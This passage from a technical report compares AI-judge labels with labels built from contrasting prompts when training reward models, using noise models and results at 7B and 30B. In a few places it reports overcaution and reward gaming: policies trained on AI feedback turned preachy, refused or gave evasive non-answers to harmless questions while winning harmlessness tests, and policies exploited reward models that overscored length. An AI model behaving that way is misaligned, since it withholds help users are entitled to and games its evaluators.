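By this measure, a reward model with 8B parameters was more accurate than either of the two frontier models, and one with 3B came within two points of Claude Opus 4. Part of that result comes from one area, Focus, where the bad responses answer a slightly altered version of the prompt, so the labels are in effect labels by construction. The three small models scored 96% or more on Focus, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.5%. Without Focus, the 8B model still leads Gemini by 81.3 to 79.3, but the 4B model falls behind Claude Opus 4 by 71.3 to 74.5. In mathematics,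 Gemini was well ahead of all three small models.

Small reward models also get some of their accuracy from larger judges. Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models on 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o. The one built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.4, and adding 80,000 pairs that Skywork had selected from existing datasets raised the score to 72.8. An 8B model can judge well on its own, but it may have been trained on a frontier model's labels.

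A 3B to 8B model trained as a reward model can therefore match a strong prompted model from 2024 or early 2025. This is not true of an 8B model that is only prompted to judge. The tests also don't establish what size would reach 78% on the Google summaries, because the tasks are different. Even scores from the same benchmark can be hard to compare, because Malik and colleagues try two prompting methods and report each judge's better score, while *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops one of the six areas and averages three runs.

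### Length bias and self-preference

Policies trained on AI labels tend to write more. In the summary experiments of Lee and colleagues, the RLAIF policy averaged 164 characters, compared with 132 for the supervised baseline. But the policy trained on human labels averaged 161, so little of the increase can be due to the AI judge. Human annotators may also favor longer answers. Tan and colleagues warn that on difficult questions people may choose an answer because it is longer or sounds more plausible. A bias that the judge and annotators share won't show up in label accuracy measured against human preferences, but it can show up on pairs with a known correct answer.

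Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text it wrote. Tan and colleagues avoided it by having one model write both responses in each pair, and the usual RLAIF procedure does the same. The risk returns when pairs mix responses from several models, one of which is the judge. It also arises in evaluation when the evaluator compares a policy trained on the evaluator's text with one that was not.

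A model that judges its own responses may also fail to recognise its own mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 64.3% of GPT-4o's pairs correctly but only 44.8% of its own. GPT-4o also did worse on Claude's pairs (53.9%) than on its own (56.6%), so Claude's pairs were somewhat harder in general, but that explains only part of Claude's 20-point drop. The test selects questions that the generator sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, which are the ones it judges least reliably. A laboratory that uses one model as both generator and judge would have the same problem on factual or mathematical prompts.

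The judging instructions can introduce biases too. When Bai and colleagues trained their policies for too long, the policies became overly harsh towards people who made harmful requests, or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". They rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or excessive reactions, which seemed to help. Yang and colleagues had to rewrite their phrase pairs for a similar reason. After changing a judge's instructions, researchers only have to relabel the existing responses, but after changing contrasting prompts they have to generate new responses as well.

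### How much accuracy reaches the policy

A 15-point gap in label accuracy between two judges had almost no visible effect on the policies trained on their labels. Lee and colleagues trained one policy on labels from the Extra-Small judge and another on labels from the Large judge. People preferred the first to the supervised baseline 68% of the time and the second 71% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.07$). After correction for length, both figures were 59%.

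The reward model may explain some of this. When trained on the Extra-Small judge's labels, it agreed with held-out human preferences 66.4% of the time, compared with 74.2% when trained on the Large judge's labels. This gap is about half the gap between the judges themselves, although the two were measured on different test pairs. Many of the small judge's errors came from position bias, which favours neither response once the two orders are averaged, and a reward model can average out such errors.

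Judge size may still matter. The evaluators compared each policy with the baseline, and comparing the two policies directly could have revealed a smaller difference. The earlier test of two sets of judging instructions did compare policies directly, and it found a difference even though label accuracy differed by only 1.9 points. The better policy in that test beat the baseline 67% of the time, while a policy apparently trained with the same recipe scored 71% in the main experiment. If the recipes were the same, repeating the experiment changed the result by more than the three-point difference between the small-judge and large-judge policies.

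Human labels produced more accurate reward models than AI labels on all three Google tasks, but not better policies. For helpful dialogue, the reward models scored 76.0% with human labels and 67.8% with AI labels, yet evaluators had no clear preference between the two policies. For harmless dialogue, they rated 88% of the RLAIF policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels. Problems with the human labels used as the reference may partly explain this mismatch. The labels came from Anthropic's earlier work, and Bai and colleagues believe the instructions led annotators to reward evasive answers. Disagreeing with such labels would lower a judge's measured accuracy even when the judge wasn't wrong.

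Other experiments suggest that a reward model's accuracy matters only up to a point. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same 8B policy with PPO. Scores on RewardBench 2 roughly predicted the policy's quality at the low end, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that performed about equally well on nine standard benchmarks. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy started from different models, even if the reward model had a high score. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse policies.

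Accuracy predicts a reward model's usefulness better when the model only chooses among finished responses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to every prompt, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen responses. An accurate 8B reward model should therefore select good responses, but it may not train a good policy.

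### Scoring the policy while it trains

In standard RLAIF, the judge labels a fixed set of pairs and then drops out of the process. The reward model then becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the responses in those pairs. Lee and colleagues tested an alternative, direct RLAIF, which has no reward model. The judge reads each new response during training and rates it from 1 to 10. The score is the average rating, weighted by the judge's probabilities:

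$$s(y\mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

where $P(i\mid y,x)$ is the probability that the judge gives to rating $i$, after rescaling so that the ten probabilities sum to one. If it gives 0.5 each to 7 and 8, the score is 7.5. The developer then converts the scores to a range from −1 to 1 and uses them as rewards.

With the Extra-Small model as judge, people preferred summaries from direct RLAIF to those from the supervised baseline 74% of the time, and to those from standard RLAIF with a judge of the same size 60% of the time. After the length correction, these figures were 65% and 56%. On helpful dialogue, direct RLAIF beat the baseline 66% of the time. The judge there had the same parameters as the policy at the start of training, so a model can improve by learning from its own ratings.

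Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons for the advantage: the judge's preferences no longer pass through a reward model that learns them imperfectly, and the scores do not go out of date. A third may be the absence of position bias, since the judge sees one response at a time. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

Labels by construction cannot fill this role because they cannot score a single new response from the policy. A reward model trained on constructed pairs can, as in the work of Yang and colleagues, but it goes out of date like any other reward model. Keeping it current would require new pairs and repeated training. Direct RLAIF avoids that work, but it has to run the judge on every response the policy generates during training, which is why the Google team chose its smallest model as the judge.

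## Why the more accurate label depends on judge noise and the quality gap

A constructed label is usually right when the two responses differ a lot in quality on average, while a judge's label is usually right when the judge's errors are small compared with the difference it has to detect. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues describe a simple model that puts both conditions on one scale.

### The noise model

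Each response has a true quality, expressed as a single number. The quality of responses to one prompt follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. Contrasting prompts produce distributions with the same standard deviation but means that differ by $d$. The judge estimates each response's quality with a separate, normally distributed random error of standard deviation $e$, and picks the response with the higher estimate.

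For a constructed pair, the true difference in quality has mean $d$ and standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$, because the variances of the two responses add. The label is right when this difference is positive, which happens with probability

$$A_{\text{construction}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

A judge in ordinary RLAIF compares two responses to the same prompt. The true difference $D$ then has mean zero, and the judge perceives $D+E$, where $E$ has standard deviation $e\sqrt{2}$. Plot each pair as a point with coordinates $D/(s\sqrt2)$ and $E/(e\sqrt2)$. The points are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The judge is wrong when $D$ and $D+E$ have opposite signs, and such points fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of $\arctan(e/s)$. Dividing the two angles by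 the full circle gives

$$A_{\text{judge}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{e}{s}\right)$$

Yang and colleagues give only the value at $e = s$, which is 0.75. The general formulas and resulting figures below are this report's own calculations.

The break-even shift is the value of $d$ at which the two accuracies are equal, and above it constructed labels are more accurate. The last column of the table converts judge accuracy into the relative number of pairs needed, using a result from *Provably Robust DPO* (2024). If random errors flip a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels, a corrected version of DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as ordinary DPO needs with clean labels.

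| Judge noise | Judge accuracy | Break-even shift $d$ | Pairs needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e = 2s$ | 64.8% | $0.54s$ | 11.5 times |
| $e = s$ | 75.0% | $0.95s$ | 4.0 times |
| $e = s/2$ | 85.2% | $1.48s$ | 2.0 times |
| $e = s/4$ | 92.2% | $2.01s$ | 1.4 times |

Against a weak judge, even a slight contrast between the prompts is enough to make the judge-free label more accurate. The number of pairs needed also falls fastest when labels are least accurate, so raising accuracy from 65% to 75% saves far more pairs than raising it from 85% to 92%. These savings are only a rough guide, because the theory assumes that every pair has the same, known chance of a flipped label, while in the noise model most errors fall on pairs that are close in quality. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the chance vary from pair to pair and proves that, with unlimited data, its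 corrected loss leads to the same model as clean labels would.

Solving the judge formula for $e$ gives the noise implied by a measured accuracy. The smallest judge of Lee and colleagues, at 62.7% accuracy, corresponds to $e \approx 2.4s$, and the largest, at 78.0%, to $e \approx 0.8s$. Contrasting prompts would need a shift of about $0.46s$ to match the smallest judge and $1.1s$ to match the largest. These estimates are rough because the reference labels contain errors and the test left out the less clear-cut pairs.

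### Judge accuracy also depends on the responses

The formula depends only on the ratio $e/s$, so the same judge is more accurate when the responses vary more in quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reaches the same conclusion with a slightly different model, in which the chance of a correct label is $\sigma(\beta\,|D|)$ and $\beta$ measures the annotator's ability. In that model, doubling the annotator's ability has the same effect as doubling the spread $s$. Accuracy is 67.5% when $\beta^2 s^2$ is 1, 77.8% when it is 4 and 84.3% when it is 10.

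Yang and colleagues expect both the spread of the responses, $s$, and the judge's noise, $e$, to shrink as models grow. If one model writes and judges the responses and the two shrink in proportion, judge accuracy doesn't change. But $d/s$ rises if the prompts still shift quality by the same amount, so the constructed labels improve. The judge can catch up in accuracy only if $e$ falls faster than $s$. A developer can make this happen by using a separate, stronger judge, which lowers $e$ without changing the generator's $s$.

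### Relabelling constructed pairs

A judge can also relabel the pairs that contrasting prompts produced. This is easier than judging two responses to one prompt, because the gaps are wider. Its accuracy is

$$A_{\text{relabel}} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{1}{s\sqrt2}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{x-d}{s\sqrt2}\right)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{|x|}{e\sqrt2}\right)dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $x$ is the true difference. The first factor is how common a difference of $x$ is among the pairs, and the second is the chance that the judge gets its sign right.

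At $d = 1.5s$, construction alone labels about 86% of pairs correctly. A judge with $e = s$ is right on about 82%, and one with $e = s/2$ on about 91%. Out of 100 pairs, the noisier judge disagrees with the constructed label on about 23. It corrects 10 labels and introduces 13 errors, so relabelling makes the data worse. The better judge disagrees on 17, correcting 11 labels and introducing 6 errors. Yang and colleagues suggest that a loss like the noisier judge's may explain why relabelling hurt their policies at 7B.

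The break-even shift for relabelling is higher than in the table above, at about $1.2s$ for $e = s$ and $2.5s$ for $e = s/2$. With $e = s/2$ and $d = 2s$, for example, constructed labels are more accurate than the judge's labels on ordinary pairs, but having the judge relabel the constructed pairs would make their labels even more accurate. So even if contrasting prompts beat RLAIF, the judge may still be useful for relabelling.

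### The best combination of the two labels

Instead of choosing between the labels, a developer can weigh them against each other. Let $m$ be the difference in quality that the judge perceives, counted as positive when it favours the constructed choice. Before the judge reads the pair, the best estimate of the true difference is $d$. Afterwards, weighting each source by the inverse of its variance, the best estimate is

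$$\hat{D} = \frac{s^2 m + e^2 d}{s^2 + e^2}$$

This is negative only when $m < -(e/s)^2 d$, so the developer should keep the constructed label unless the judge's margin against it exceeds $(e/s)^2 d$.

At $d = 1.5s$, that margin is $0.375s$ for a judge with $e = s/2$, $1.5s$ for one with $e = s$, and $6s$ for one with $e = 2s$, which would overrule fewer than one label in 100. The rule makes even the judge with $e = s$ useful:

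| Labels on pairs with $d = 1.5s$ | Judge with $e = s$ | Judge with $e = s/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Construction alone | 86% | 86% |
| Judge alone | 82% | 91% |
| Combined rule | 88% | 92% |

In practice, nobody knows $s$, $e$ or $d$, and an AI judge returns a probability instead of a margin in units of quality. A developer could still rank the judge's disagreements by confidence and use a small set of human labels to find the confidence above which the judge is right more often than not.

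### The price of a large gap

A stronger contrast makes the constructed labels more accurate. At $d = 3s$, about 98% of them are correct. But Yang and colleagues note that pushing accuracy towards 100% leaves mostly very easy examples for training.

They also simulated hard examples, meaning pairs whose true qualities differed by at most 0.2, with $s = e = 1$. The judge was right on 52.8% of them. Constructed labels at $d = 3$ were right on 57.4%. The reason is that when the means are far apart, a pair in which the positive response is slightly better is more common than one in which it is slightly worse. For a true gap of size $x$, the constructed label is right with probability

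$$P(\text{correct}\mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{d\,x}{s^2}\right)$$

On the closest pairs, this beats the judge whenever $d$ exceeds about $1.13\,s^2/e$. This threshold is $1.13s$ for a judge with $e = s$ and $2.26s$ for one with $e = s/2$. However, at $d = 3s$, only about 1.2% of constructed pairs are this close, compared with 11% of pairs from a single prompt.

Statisticians measure how much a comparison can teach by its Fisher information, which determines how precisely the data pin down a model's parameters. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply it to reward models. For a single feature that differs by $\Delta$ between the two responses, a comparison contributes

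$$I = p(1-p)\,\Delta^2$$

where $p$ is the probability that the first response wins. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even contest and 0.02 when one side wins 98% of the time. Shen and colleagues compare such a pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, whose result reveals little about either player. But $\Delta$ also grows with the gap, so the closest pairs aren't the most informative either. If quality is the only feature and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the information peaks where $p$ is about 0.92.

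Experiments also favour fairly wide quality gaps. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled 200 responses per prompt from each of four models and scored them with a reward model. For each model, they built 21 sets of pairs from seven points in the score distribution and trained a policy with DPO on each set. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing a response two standard deviations above the mean with one two below it gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.18% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions. When the rejected response was instead one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate fell to 34.63%. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest was about three points worse than the best pairing. It also had the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting.

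The best gap was thus four standard deviations, while two random responses to one prompt differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average. This makes it less likely that pairs at $d = 1.5s$ or even $3s$ are too easy to be useful. The comparison is inexact because the standard deviation is of a reward model's scores, not of true quality. Pairs with a small gap also contain more wrong labels, so the experiment can't separate the effect of easier pairs from the effect of more accurate labels.

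Yang and colleagues nevertheless recommend a weaker contrast for larger models, though they used the same prompts at 30B as at 7B and did not test weaker ones. If $s$ halved while $d$ stayed the same, a shift of $1.5s$ would become $3s$. Accuracy would rise from 86% to 98%, but nearly all the close pairs would be lost. They also suggest that a developer with a strong judge could deliberately generate responses that are closer than randomly sampled ones. This would be worthwhile only if the judge still labelled those pairs accurately. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) warns that pairs on which a reward model strongly contradicts the policy look valuable for training but may be mislabelled.

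### What a shared bias changes

The model assumes that errors are independent from one response to the next. Independent errors increase the amount of data needed but don't change what the reward model eventually learns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports an experiment in which random preference noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The improvement with model size followed the same trend as with clean labels, though slightly less tightly, and the paper suggests that more comparisons would average out the noise.

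A shared bias changes what the reward model learns. Suppose a judge makes no random errors but scores each response by quality plus length, and that length varies independently of quality with the same spread. Its labels are right 75% of the time, the same as those of an unbiased judge with $e = s$. With enough pairs, a reward model trained on the unbiased judge's labels learns to rank by quality, while one trained on the biased judge's labels learns to rank by quality plus length and orders a quarter of same-prompt pairs wrongly, no matter how much data the developer adds.

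*ABC-Align* (2026) builds this kind of judge for a synthetic test. The true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features, and the biased teacher adds a fixed error to the weights. The teacher labels without random noise, but a larger error in the weights produces more wrong labels. The share of wrong labels is the angle between the true and biased weight vectors divided by $\pi$, which is the earlier formula for judge accuracy with bias in place of noise.

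Training a policy can make the bias worse because, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain, training pushes the policy toward responses that the reward model scores too highly. In the example above, a longer answer would increase the policy's reward as much as an equivalent improvement in quality.

Constructed labels can be biased in the same way, through the accidental markers described earlier. If several independent traits differ between the two prompts, a reward model trained on the pairs gives trait $k$ the weight

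$$w_k = \frac{d_k}{s_k^2}$$

where $d_k$ is the shift in that trait and $s_k$ its spread. Suppose the positive prompt raises quality by 1.5 standard deviations and politeness by the same amount. The labels are still 86% accurate, since politeness has no effect on which response is truly better. But the reward model values the two traits equally, so it orders only 75% of same-prompt pairs correctly. A reward model trained on an unbiased judge's 75%-accurate labels would eventually do better. This reverses the ranking by label accuracy, and it supports the advice of Yang and colleagues to keep the wording of the two prompts as similar as possible.

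There is direct evidence that real judges also make systematic errors. Independent noise cannot push accuracy below 50%, however large $e$ is. But on harmlessness, the judge labels of Yang and colleagues agreed with a reward model trained on human preferences less than half the time, so either the judge or the human labels must have contained a systematic error.

### Other limits of the model

The combined rule also needs the judge's errors to be independent of the generator's. When the same model is both generator and judge, it may overlook its own mistakes, so its agreement with the constructed label is weak evidence that the label is right.

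The model uses only the difference between the two responses, so improving the chosen one and worsening the rejected one have the same effect on label accuracy. The two changes may affect training differently, though. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* proves, under simplifying assumptions, that a DPO step leaves the probability of an excellent response unchanged if nothing like it appears in the training pairs. A developer who creates the gap entirely with a harsher negative prompt could get accurate labels but few good responses for the policy to learn from.

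A single value of $e$ is also unrealistic, because judges are better at some tasks than others. Suppose a judge has $e = s/4$ on half the prompts, such as everyday requests, and $e = 2s$ on the other half, such as difficult mathematics. Its average accuracy is about 78%, below the 86% that construction reaches at $d = 1.5s$. But using the judge for the first half and construction for the second would give about 89%, provided that contrasting prompts shift quality on the mathematics. A developer should therefore measure judge accuracy separately for each kind of prompt.

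## Contrasting prompts against an AI judge at 7B and 30B

The claim that judge-free labels lose their advantage as the judge improves rests mainly on one experiment from 2023. Yang and colleagues compared their method, reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD), with RLAIF at 7B and 30B. RLCD generates each pair of responses from two contrasting prompts and labels the response from the positive prompt as preferred.

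### How the experiment worked

LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-30B, with no training beyond pretraining, generated the preference data. In the RLAIF runs, the same model wrote both responses from the plain prompt and then judged them. Yang and colleagues trained the policy with PPO. Both the policy and the reward model always started from LLaMA-7B, so moving to 30B changed only the data.

The harmlessness prompts are conversations that often contain offensive or unethical requests. The helpfulness prompts mostly ask for information or advice, and the outlining prompts ask for a story outline based on a short premise.

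The judge's prompt contained the conversation, an instruction such as "Please choose the response that is more helpful", and the two responses as options (A) and (B), with no worked examples. The judge wrote no reasoning, and its probabilities for the two letters became a soft label. Yang and colleagues do not describe repeating the comparison with the order reversed. They note that LLaMA-7B may have favoured the second response. In the five harmlessness pairs they reproduce, LLaMA-7B chose the second response every time, while LLaMA-30B chose it three times.

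For the harmlessness and helpfulness tasks, Yang and colleagues tried six KL penalty strengths and four training lengths. For each method, they kept the combination that scored best on that method's own reward model. A poor reward model could therefore both train the policy badly and lead to the wrong settings being selected.

GPT-4 then compared the finished policies on 1,000 prompts per measure, and human annotators compared them on 200. GPT-4 and the annotators also judged helpfulness on the harmlessness prompts, because several of the judging instructions include it.

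### The lead at each size

The human scores in the table are RLCD's averages on an eight-point scale. The two methods' scores add up to 9, so 4.5 is a tie.

| Measure | RLCD's win rate over RLAIF (GPT-4), 7B | 30B | RLCD's human score, 7B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 84.8% | 60.3% | 5.62 | 4.71 |
| Helpfulness on harmlessness prompts | 71.0% | 55.3% | 4.64 | 4.50 |
| Helpfulness | 85.4% | 47.8% | 5.88 | 4.51 |
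| Story outlines | 78.5% | 35.9% | 5.97 | 4.76 |

With 1,000 comparisons, the 95% margin of sampling error on a win rate $p$ is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{1000}}$$

which is between 2.2 and 3.1 percentage points for these results. At 30B, GPT-4 clearly preferred RLCD on both harmlessness-prompt measures and clearly preferred RLAIF on outlines, while the helpfulness result is compatible with a tie. RLCD's win rate fell by 16 to 43 points between the two sizes, and the margin on each fall is only about 4 points. These margins cover the choice of test prompts but not the variation between training runs.

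Yang and colleagues do not give the spread of the human scores. If the ratings were spread evenly over the eight points, the margin of error on each average would be about 0.3, and all four human results at 30B would be compatible with a tie. People never scored RLCD below RLAIF. RLCD's lead shrank from 7B to 30B in the human scores, as it did in GPT-4's, with three of the four human scores falling by 0.9 or more.

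The result for outlines at 30B is the least certain. GPT-4 preferred RLAIF's outlines 64.1% of the time, while people slightly preferred RLCD's. GPT-4 and people agreed on 59.0% of the outline pairs they both judged, down from 77.5% at 7B, and they would agree on about half by chance. RLAIF's only clear win in the main comparison therefore depends on an evaluator whose choices were only loosely related to people's.

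### Both policies changed

The smaller lead suggests that the judge improved, but RLCD may also have got worse. Yang and colleagues compared RLCD with the untrained LLaMA-7B at both sizes, which provides a fixed reference point. They did not compare RLAIF with it. If GPT-4's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, though, the two sets of RLCD results imply approximate win rates for RLAIF:

| Measure | RLCD over base LLaMA-7B, 7B data | 30B data | RLAIF over base (implied), 7B data | 30B data |
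|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 82.8% | 78.9% | 46% | 71% |
| Helpfulness on harmlessness prompts | 77.0% | 78.3% | 58% | 74% |
| Helpfulness | 90.7% | 81.3% | 63% | 83% |
| Story outlines | 76.0% | 55.7% | 46% | 69% |

RLAIF improved on every measure, but RLCD also lost part of its lead through its own decline. In log-odds, that decline accounts for nearly half of the lead it lost on helpfulness and outlines, and about a fifth on harmlessness.

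In the human evaluation, RLCD's score against base LLaMA also fell on outlines, from 6.02 to 5.03, but barely changed on helpfulness, from 6.52 to 6.42. One possible cause of the decline is that the contrast between the prompts, which was the same at both sizes, was too strong for the larger generator.

Yang and colleagues also scored the policies' outputs with a held-out reward model trained on Anthropic's human labels. On helpfulness, RLAIF's average reward rose from 0.06 to 0.91 as the data model grew, while RLCD's fell from 0.98 to 0.80. On harmlessness, both methods' rewards fell slightly and RLCD's lead stayed at about 0.3. RLCD's lead on harmlessness therefore shrank in the judgements of GPT-4 and people, but not in the reward model's scores.

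### Relabelling the same pairs

RLCD and RLAIF differ in both the response pairs and the labels. To separate the effects of these differences, Yang and colleagues had the judge relabel the pairs from contrasting prompts, a variant they call RLCD-Rescore, and trained new policies on the relabeled pairs. They then used GPT-4 to compare these policies with the ones trained on the constructed labels.

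| Measure | Constructed labels preferred, 7B | 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 86.0% | 54.6% |
| Helpfulness on harmlessness prompts | 75.8% | 53.2% |
| Helpfulness | 86.3% | 47.3% |
| Story outlines | 88.8% | 36.4% |

At 7B, the constructed labels were far better than the AI judge's. LLaMA-7B could write contrasting responses more reliably than it could tell them apart afterwards. At 30B, the constructed labels were still slightly better on the harmlessness prompts, but they tied on helpfulness and were worse on outlines.

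The 30B results for helpfulness and outlines are within a point of those against ordinary RLAIF (47.8% and 35.9%). Changing only the labels therefore reproduced the whole difference between the methods on those two tasks. It seems to have mattered little whether the pairs came from contrasting prompts or from one plain prompt.

The 7B results are harder to explain by random error. RLCD's margin over the relabelled version was slightly larger than its margin over ordinary RLAIF on three measures, and ten points larger on outlines. Under the noise model, relabelling should instead have produced better policies than ordinary RLAIF.

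A systematic error could produce this pattern. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small model asked which response is "less harmful" may react to the word "harmful" and choose the worse one. Such a judge would be wrong more consistently when the responses differ more. But this cannot explain the results for outlines, because the instructions for judging them do not mention harm.

Even with relabelling, the comparison across sizes does not separate the judge's effect from the generator's. Having LLaMA-30B judge pairs written by LLaMA-7B would have isolated the judge's effect.

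### Changes to the RLAIF runs

Yang and colleagues also tested whether details of their RLAIF setup explained its poor results at 7B. The table gives RLCD's win rate against each version of that setup, as judged by GPT-4.

| Version of RLAIF at 7B | Harmlessness | Helpfulness on harmlessness prompts | Helpfulness | Outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.8% | 71.0% | 85.4% | 78.5% |
| Single winners instead of soft labels | 85.3% | 72.7% | 87.5% | 71.3% |
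| Both responses written from the positive prompt | 81.2% | 70.7% | 89.9% | 81.0% |
| Worked examples for the judge | 80.2% | 62.9% | not tested | not tested |
| 20% human-labelled data, in both methods | 68.9% | 59.4% | 55.8% | not tested |

The main problem with LLaMA-7B as a judge was which response it chose, more than how confidently it chose. Its soft labels were another plausible cause, because the probabilities were usually close to 0.5, and the resulting reward model gave the human-preferred response in helpfulness pairs an average probability of just 0.508. However, converting the labels to single winners, which removed the weak preferences, helped only on outlines.

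Generating both responses from the positive prompt did not help RLAIF much either. RLCD's lead stayed about the same, so the benefit came from the contrast between the two prompts. RLCD was also well ahead, at 80.3%, in the separate experiment that used only phrases about harm.

Adding human labels made the largest difference. When they made up a fifth of the data in both methods, RLCD's win rate on helpfulness fell from 85.4% to 55.8%. A lab that already has some human comparisons may therefore gain much less from switching to contrasting prompts than one with none.

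The only change that Yang and colleagues also tested at 30B was giving the judge worked examples, which they took from *Constitutional AI*. With these examples, the RLAIF reward model's agreement with human labels on harmlessness rose from 45.7% to 57.0%, slightly above the 55.9% of RLCD's reward model. GPT-4 then preferred RLAIF on harmlessness 57.9% of the time, but preferred RLCD on helpfulness 56.9% of the time.

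Much of that harmlessness win came from a policy that had learned to avoid answering. It said, in nearly the same words, that it was not sure how to help both when asked for ethnic insults and when a person mentioned having just flown from Los Angeles to Atlanta. Yang and colleagues suspect that the judge's worked examples caused this because all of them dealt with harm. RLCD's prompts had no worked examples, so the judge also had extra help in this comparison.

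### More accurate labels with a smaller lead

At 30B, RLCD's labels were still more accurate than the judge's, although RLCD had lost most of its lead in win rate. The table compares the accuracy of the labels, measured against the held-out reward model, with that of the reward models trained on them, measured against 2,000 human-labelled pairs.

| Task and data model | Judge's labels | Constructed labels | Reward model from judge's labels | Reward model from constructed labels |
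|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, 7B | 44% | 54% | 35.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness, 30B | 46% | 60% | 45.7% | 55.9% |
| Helpfulness, 7B | 56% | 68% | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Helpfulness, 30B | 66% | 74% | 66.2% | 66.7% |

Part of the answer for helpfulness is that the two sets of labels cover different pairs, and the judge's pairs were probably harder. The reward models were evaluated on the same test, and at 30B their scores were only half a point apart. The advantage in label accuracy had disappeared at that stage, so a near tie between the policies is expected.

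Another part may be diminishing returns from better labels. By the sample-size rule from *Provably Robust DPO*, $N$ pairs with label accuracy $A$ are worth roughly

$$N_{\text{clean}} = N(2A-1)^2$$

pairs with perfect labels. For 40,000 helpfulness pairs, this gives about 600 for the judge at 7B and 5,200 for the constructed labels. At 30B, the figures are 4,100 and 9,200. The gap in accuracy narrowed only from 12 points to 8, but the constructed labels went from being worth about nine times as much to a little over twice as much. If each additional clean pair helps less than the last, the resulting policies would be much closer at 30B. These numbers indicate only the rough scale.

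A third possible explanation is that contrasting prompts produce responses unlike those the reward model must later score. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, classify RLCD's responses as off-policy, meaning that they do not come from the policy's normal distribution, and RLAIF's as on-policy. They regard the labels of both methods as noisy. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *RMBoost*, make a similar argument in mathematical form. Leaving label errors aside, training on pairs from contrasting prompts is like training on ordinary pairs with the weight

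$$w = \frac{\pi(y_c\mid p_+)\,\pi(y_r\mid p_-)}{\pi(y_c\mid p)\,\pi(y_r\mid p)}$$

where $p$ is the plain prompt, $p_+$ and $p_-$ are its positive and negative versions, and $\pi$ is the generator. If the contrasting prompts changed nothing, every weight would be 1. The stronger the contrast, the more the training concentrates on responses that the plain prompt would rarely produce.

This explanation only partly fits the experiment. At 30B, LLaMA-30B generated the pairs for both methods while the policy was LLaMA-7B, so RLAIF's pairs were off-policy too. At 7B, RLAIF's pairs were on-policy, yet that is where it lost by the most. The mismatch between the pairs and the policy may matter once the judge is accurate enough, but it cannot be the main reason for the result.

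The pairs were probably not too easy, either. Even at 30B, about a quarter of the constructed helpfulness labels and 40% of the harmlessness labels differed from the held-out reward model's.

On harmlessness, label accuracy poorly predicts how well the policy performs. LLaMA-7B's labels were worse than guessing, and the resulting reward model matched human preferences on only 35.6% of pairs. Yet the policy trained with it scored 1.11 on the held-out reward model, well above the untuned model's 0.26. Perhaps some of the gain came from simpler improvements that an untuned model has not yet learned, such as ending a reply cleanly. The harmlessness labels also came from instructions that often called for helpfulness, whereas the human annotators judged only harmlessness.

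### Length, repetition and the evaluator

RLCD's policies wrote much longer responses than RLAIF's at 7B, and the difference narrowed at 30B. The table gives average lengths in tokens.

| Task | RLCD, 7B | RLAIF, 7B | RLCD, 30B | RLAIF, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 67 | 42 | 73 | 78 |
| Helpfulness | 118 | 35 | 108 | 85 |
| Outlines | 116 | 55 | 139 | 89 |

On helpfulness, RLCD's responses were 3.3 times as long as RLAIF's at 7B but only 1.3 times at 30B, while its win rate fell from 85.4% to 47.8%. The evaluators' preference for longer responses may explain part of this fall, and using human scores does not remove the problem. Yang and colleagues report no win rates corrected for length, although such a correction mattered in the Google summary experiments, where the compared lengths were much closer.

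Some of the extra length was useful. When asked what Thomas Edison invented, the 7B RLAIF policy replied only that he was an American inventor and businessman. The RLCD policy listed inventions including the phonograph and the motion picture camera, and gave a short history of the light bulb. An evaluator with no preference for length would probably still have chosen the RLCD policy's answer.

Length does not explain the outline results either. At 30B, RLCD's outlines were more than 50% longer than RLAIF's, yet GPT-4 preferred RLAIF's. The untrained model's outlines were even longer, at 159 tokens, mainly because of bad formatting, and they lost to both RLCD policies. Length probably exaggerated RLCD's lead at 7B, especially on helpfulness, but the data do not show by how much.

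RLCD's lead on harmlessness at 7B may partly reflect frequent refusals, which can do well on a harmlessness test. In a 10,000-word sample of the 7B RLCD policy's replies, only 66% of the three-word sequences were distinct, compared with 97% for RLAIF. Yang and colleagues attribute this to repeated wording in refusals, which were often correct. At 30B, the figures were 91% for RLCD and 93% for RLAIF, so the larger RLCD policy may not have learned to refuse as often.

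### How far the 2023 result extends

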